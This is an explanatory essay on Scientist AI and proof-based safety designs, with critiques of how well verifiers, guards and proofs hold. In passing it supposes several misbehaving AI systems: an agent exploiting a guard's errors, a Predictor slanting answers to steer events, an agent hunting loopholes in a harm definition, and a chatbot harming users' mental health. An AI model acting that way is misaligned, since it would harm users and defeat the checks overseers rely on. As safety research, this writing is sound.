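Fornasiere and colleagues compare Scientist AI to proof systems in which a limited but trustworthy verifier checks a powerful, untrusted prover. The comparison has an important weakness, because the judge in Scientist AI is a trained network, and no theorem guarantees that a misleading argument won't cause it to judge wrongly. In an interactive proof, soundness comes from fixed rules and holds against every strategy the prover might use.

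Bengio accepts that this matters when the network has to guard against a hostile AI. In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, he called the completely adversarial case "hopeless", because a determined agent can always find an error in an imperfect guard. He proposes training the agent and the guard together as one network, so that the agent never learns to exploit the guard's errors. The system would also reject questions on which the guard's answer is unreliable.

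### The formal safety argument

Even an accurate Predictor could cause harm if it slanted a few answers to influence events. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the risk with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup, then makes the prediction come true by playing badly for Brazil. The design therefore requires consequence invariance, which means training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its predictions. The Predictor learns only to explain a fixed set of past records.

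Some predictions affect what they predict. Suppose that when the system announces a probability q that a candidate will win, voters respond so that the true probability becomes 0.2 + 0.6q. Only an announcement of 0.5 remains correct. Other cases have several such answers or none, and the scaffold, an ordinary program around the network, then chooses using explicit rules that people can inspect. The Predictor has to estimate what would happen after each possible announcement, and Fornasiere and colleagues say making those estimates accurate is still an open problem.

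Before releasing any answer, the scaffold also queries the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm with and without the release. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that giving this answer would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds it. The formal rule compares the log-odds of harm in the two cases. If the chance of harm without the answer is 1%, releasing it raises the log-odds from −4.60 to −0.85.

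The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one whose use would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than an allowed amount despite these checks. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. Let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Then

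probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. This follows because if the share in every band is at most C × R, so is the average over all the bands. The safety claim therefore depends on whether C and R are small, and Bengio and colleagues say neither can be computed directly in practice.

They argue for a small R because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. They imagine a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, with 100 critical messages to each. The Predictor would have to wrongly approve all 10,000 messages. If 1% of Predictors made each error, independently of the others, the share that made all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

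Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only as an illustration. It is so small because it treats the errors as independent, which the theorem doesn't assume. A single mistake, such as treating flattery as always harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors at once. If 1% of Predictors made that mistake, about 1% would be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge a related problem, that dangerous Predictors might not be rare if the errors that make them dangerous hardly affect the training loss.

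Experiments could show that R is large if a search found many dangerous Predictors with similar loss. They could hardly show that R is small, because a random network almost never predicts as well as a trained one, so researchers can't sample random networks from the bands that matter most.

The case for a small C is that nothing in the training is aimed at producing dangerous Predictors. This gives good reason to expect that the Predictor won't learn to manipulate people as a way to earn rewards. Training could still favour dangerous Predictors by accident, and the theorem assumes a limit on how strongly it does.

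The theorem also measures danger by the ideal posterior rather than by actual outcomes. If the data contain no hint that a chemical is lethal, even a perfect Predictor will approve it, and that Predictor still counts as safe under the theorem. Small risks can also accumulate. If each of 1,000 answers raises the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the increases add up, the odds rise by a factor of about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues note that someone would have to check or assume that the total stays acceptable, for example by setting a risk budget for the whole period of use.

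### Designs that require a proof before acting

In 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* that mathematical proof is the only path to controllable AI at or above human level. Their central point was that even a superintelligent machine can't do what is provably impossible. They proposed letting neural networks discover how to do a task, then converting what they learn into ordinary code with a proof that the code meets its requirements. Hardware would run only programs that come with such a proof. The proposal extends Necula's proof-carrying code to chips and other physical devices, with sensors to detect tampering.

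A larger group published *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* in 2024. David Dalrymple was its first author, and Tegmark, Omohundro and Bengio were among the others. The framework has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- The specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

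For example, suppose a water tank overflows above 100 units. The world model might be that 2 to 5 units flow in each hour, and that an open valve lets out 6 units an hour. The specification is that the tank never overflows. The AI proposes a controller that reads the level every hour and keeps the valve open for the next hour if the level is 90 or more. Suppose the tank starts below 90. When a reading is below 90, the level can rise by at most 5 before the next reading, so it stays below 95. When a reading is from 90 to 95, the valve is open and the level falls. The tank therefore never overflows. A fixed program can check this argument however the AI found it.

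Real systems also involve chance, so the certificate may instead put an upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification. An idea that Bengio credits to Dalrymple combines the two families. A neural network would construct a proof that, under every plausible theory, the probability of an action causing major harm is no higher than a certain limit. It could do this by dividing the theories into groups and proving a limit for each group, so that the checker doesn't have to consider each theory separately.

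Dalrymple also designed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched in 2024. Its goal is a "gatekeeper", a system that uses AI to build world models and proofs for a particular task, such as balancing an electricity grid, and then lets another AI act only within proven limits. The programme originally had three strands: mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. In late 2025, ARIA dropped the planned next phase of the machine-learning strand, because frontier models were advancing so quickly, and put more emphasis on the mathematical tools.

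### Can anyone define harm?

Bengio, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, told 80,000 Hours that where people and society are involved, it is "essentially impossible" to write a formula that equals 1 when harm occurs and 0 when it doesn't. This is a serious objection to requiring a proof before every action.

Supporters of that approach can reply that a specification needn't cover every kind of harm. "The tank never overflows" and "this program never reads another user's files" are both precise and useful. But this reply is weaker for the harms people fear most from AI. For example, engineers might prove that a DNA synthesizer refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens, but the proof wouldn't cover a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list. Narrow rules can go wrong too, as the errors in translated access policies showed.

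Scientist AI leaves the definition of harm in ordinary language and lets the Predictor account for several interpretations. Suppose an action has no chance of causing harm under one interpretation and a 20% chance under another. If the two are equally likely, the estimated risk is 10%, which is probably high enough to block the action. This is a sensible way to handle ambiguity, but it fails if the Predictor omits the relevant interpretation, and no fixed program can check whether it has.

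According to Bengio and colleagues, a definition of harm that withstood optimization pressure would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". They argue that their own definition can be imperfect because the Predictor isn't trained to avoid harm as they define it, so it has no incentive to look for loopholes. An agent whose actions were screened by the Predictor would have that incentive.

### Can a proof about a model hold in the world?

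Andrew Dickson made the best-known case against the proof-based designs in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that proofs apply to symbols, while safety is about physical systems that people can describe only roughly. In the tank example, if a storm sends in 12 units an hour, the tank can overflow in 50 minutes even though every step of the proof remains valid.

Computer hardware can behave differently from the model a proof relies on. In 2014, researchers showed that repeatedly reading certain rows of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows. A program could therefore alter another program's data despite a valid proof that it never writes outside its own memory.

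Designers can respond in two main ways. They can use a more cautious world model, such as one that allows for an inflow of 12 units. The original controller would then fail the check, and the designers would have to install a larger valve and open it sooner. They can also monitor the world model's assumptions while the system runs. If a sensor measured the inflow every ten minutes, the system could open an emergency spillway before the tank overflowed, though hourly readings might be too late.

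These replies are convincing for tanks, and probably for some power grids and factories, where engineers already know the main ways things go wrong. They are much less convincing for human bodies and societies. Dickson argued that the AI threats of greatest concern involve systems that are too complex to model well and whose starting conditions nobody could measure accurately enough. A cautious model of how millions of people might respond to a chatbot would have to allow for so many outcomes that almost nothing the chatbot wrote would be provably safe.

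### Can a system learn causes without acting?

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on an online forum, objects that no amount of passive data can reveal what causes what. For example, 80% of people who take a vitamin might be healthy, compared with 50% of other people. The vitamin may improve health, or careful people may be more likely to both take vitamins and look after themselves in other ways. These explanations predict different results if everyone took the vitamin, but more data of the same kind won't show which is right. A commenter replies that an AI could assume that causes come before effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes. Another comment objects that the AI would then be indexing human knowledge instead of doing science.

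Bengio starts from the same premise. *AI Scientists* points out that even an infinite dataset is generally compatible with many causal theories, and it proposes keeping all of them. If the two vitamin theories are equally likely, the Predictor should expect 65% of the people who don't now take the vitamin to be healthy after starting it, which is the average of the theories' predictions of 50% and 80%. The Predictor can also learn from other people's experiments, because the report of a randomized trial contains the result of an action, even though the AI didn't take that action itself.

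A passive system may therefore still be able to learn about causes, despite the objection. But it will be unsure about actions unlike any that people have tried, and advice may be most valuable for those actions. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a later version could choose experiments by how much they would teach it, subject to a safety check, but that version would be an agent. The formal argument also assumes that whatever governs future events was already at work in the past. Bengio and colleagues consider this reasonable for causal laws, though the data may contain few examples of the relevant mechanism.

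### What researchers have built

Proof-based designs have working examples in software. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The program had about 8,700 lines of code and the proof about 200,000. Tegmark and Omohundro predicted that AI would make such proofs take much less work, and AI systems now write long machine-checked proofs in mathematics.

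Converting neural networks into verifiable code has gone more slowly and is still far from working for large language models. In 2024, Tegmark's group turned small networks into short programs for 32 of 62 simple tasks, such as adding binary numbers.

Scientist AI is at an earlier stage. Richardson and colleagues have a working program that measures inconsistency in suitable networks of variables, and Samiei and colleagues tested their training method on small artificial networks. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for tagging the data but give no complete procedure, and they leave most tests of their assumptions to future work. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described the system as under construction.

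Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantees require training from scratch. The theorem relies on dangerous Predictors being rare among random networks, and they may not be rare among networks that have already learned to imitate people. Further training of an existing model would be much cheaper, and he thinks it might improve honesty in practice, but the theorem wouldn't apply.

LawZero plans to try both approaches, using existing models as well as new ones with fewer than about 10 billion parameters. At the time of the interview, it had raised about $35 million from philanthropists and was negotiating with governments for more. Bengio expects a full-size version to cost about as much to train as an ordinary frontier model, which is more than LawZero can afford. He hopes the smaller experiments will persuade a company or a government to pay for one.
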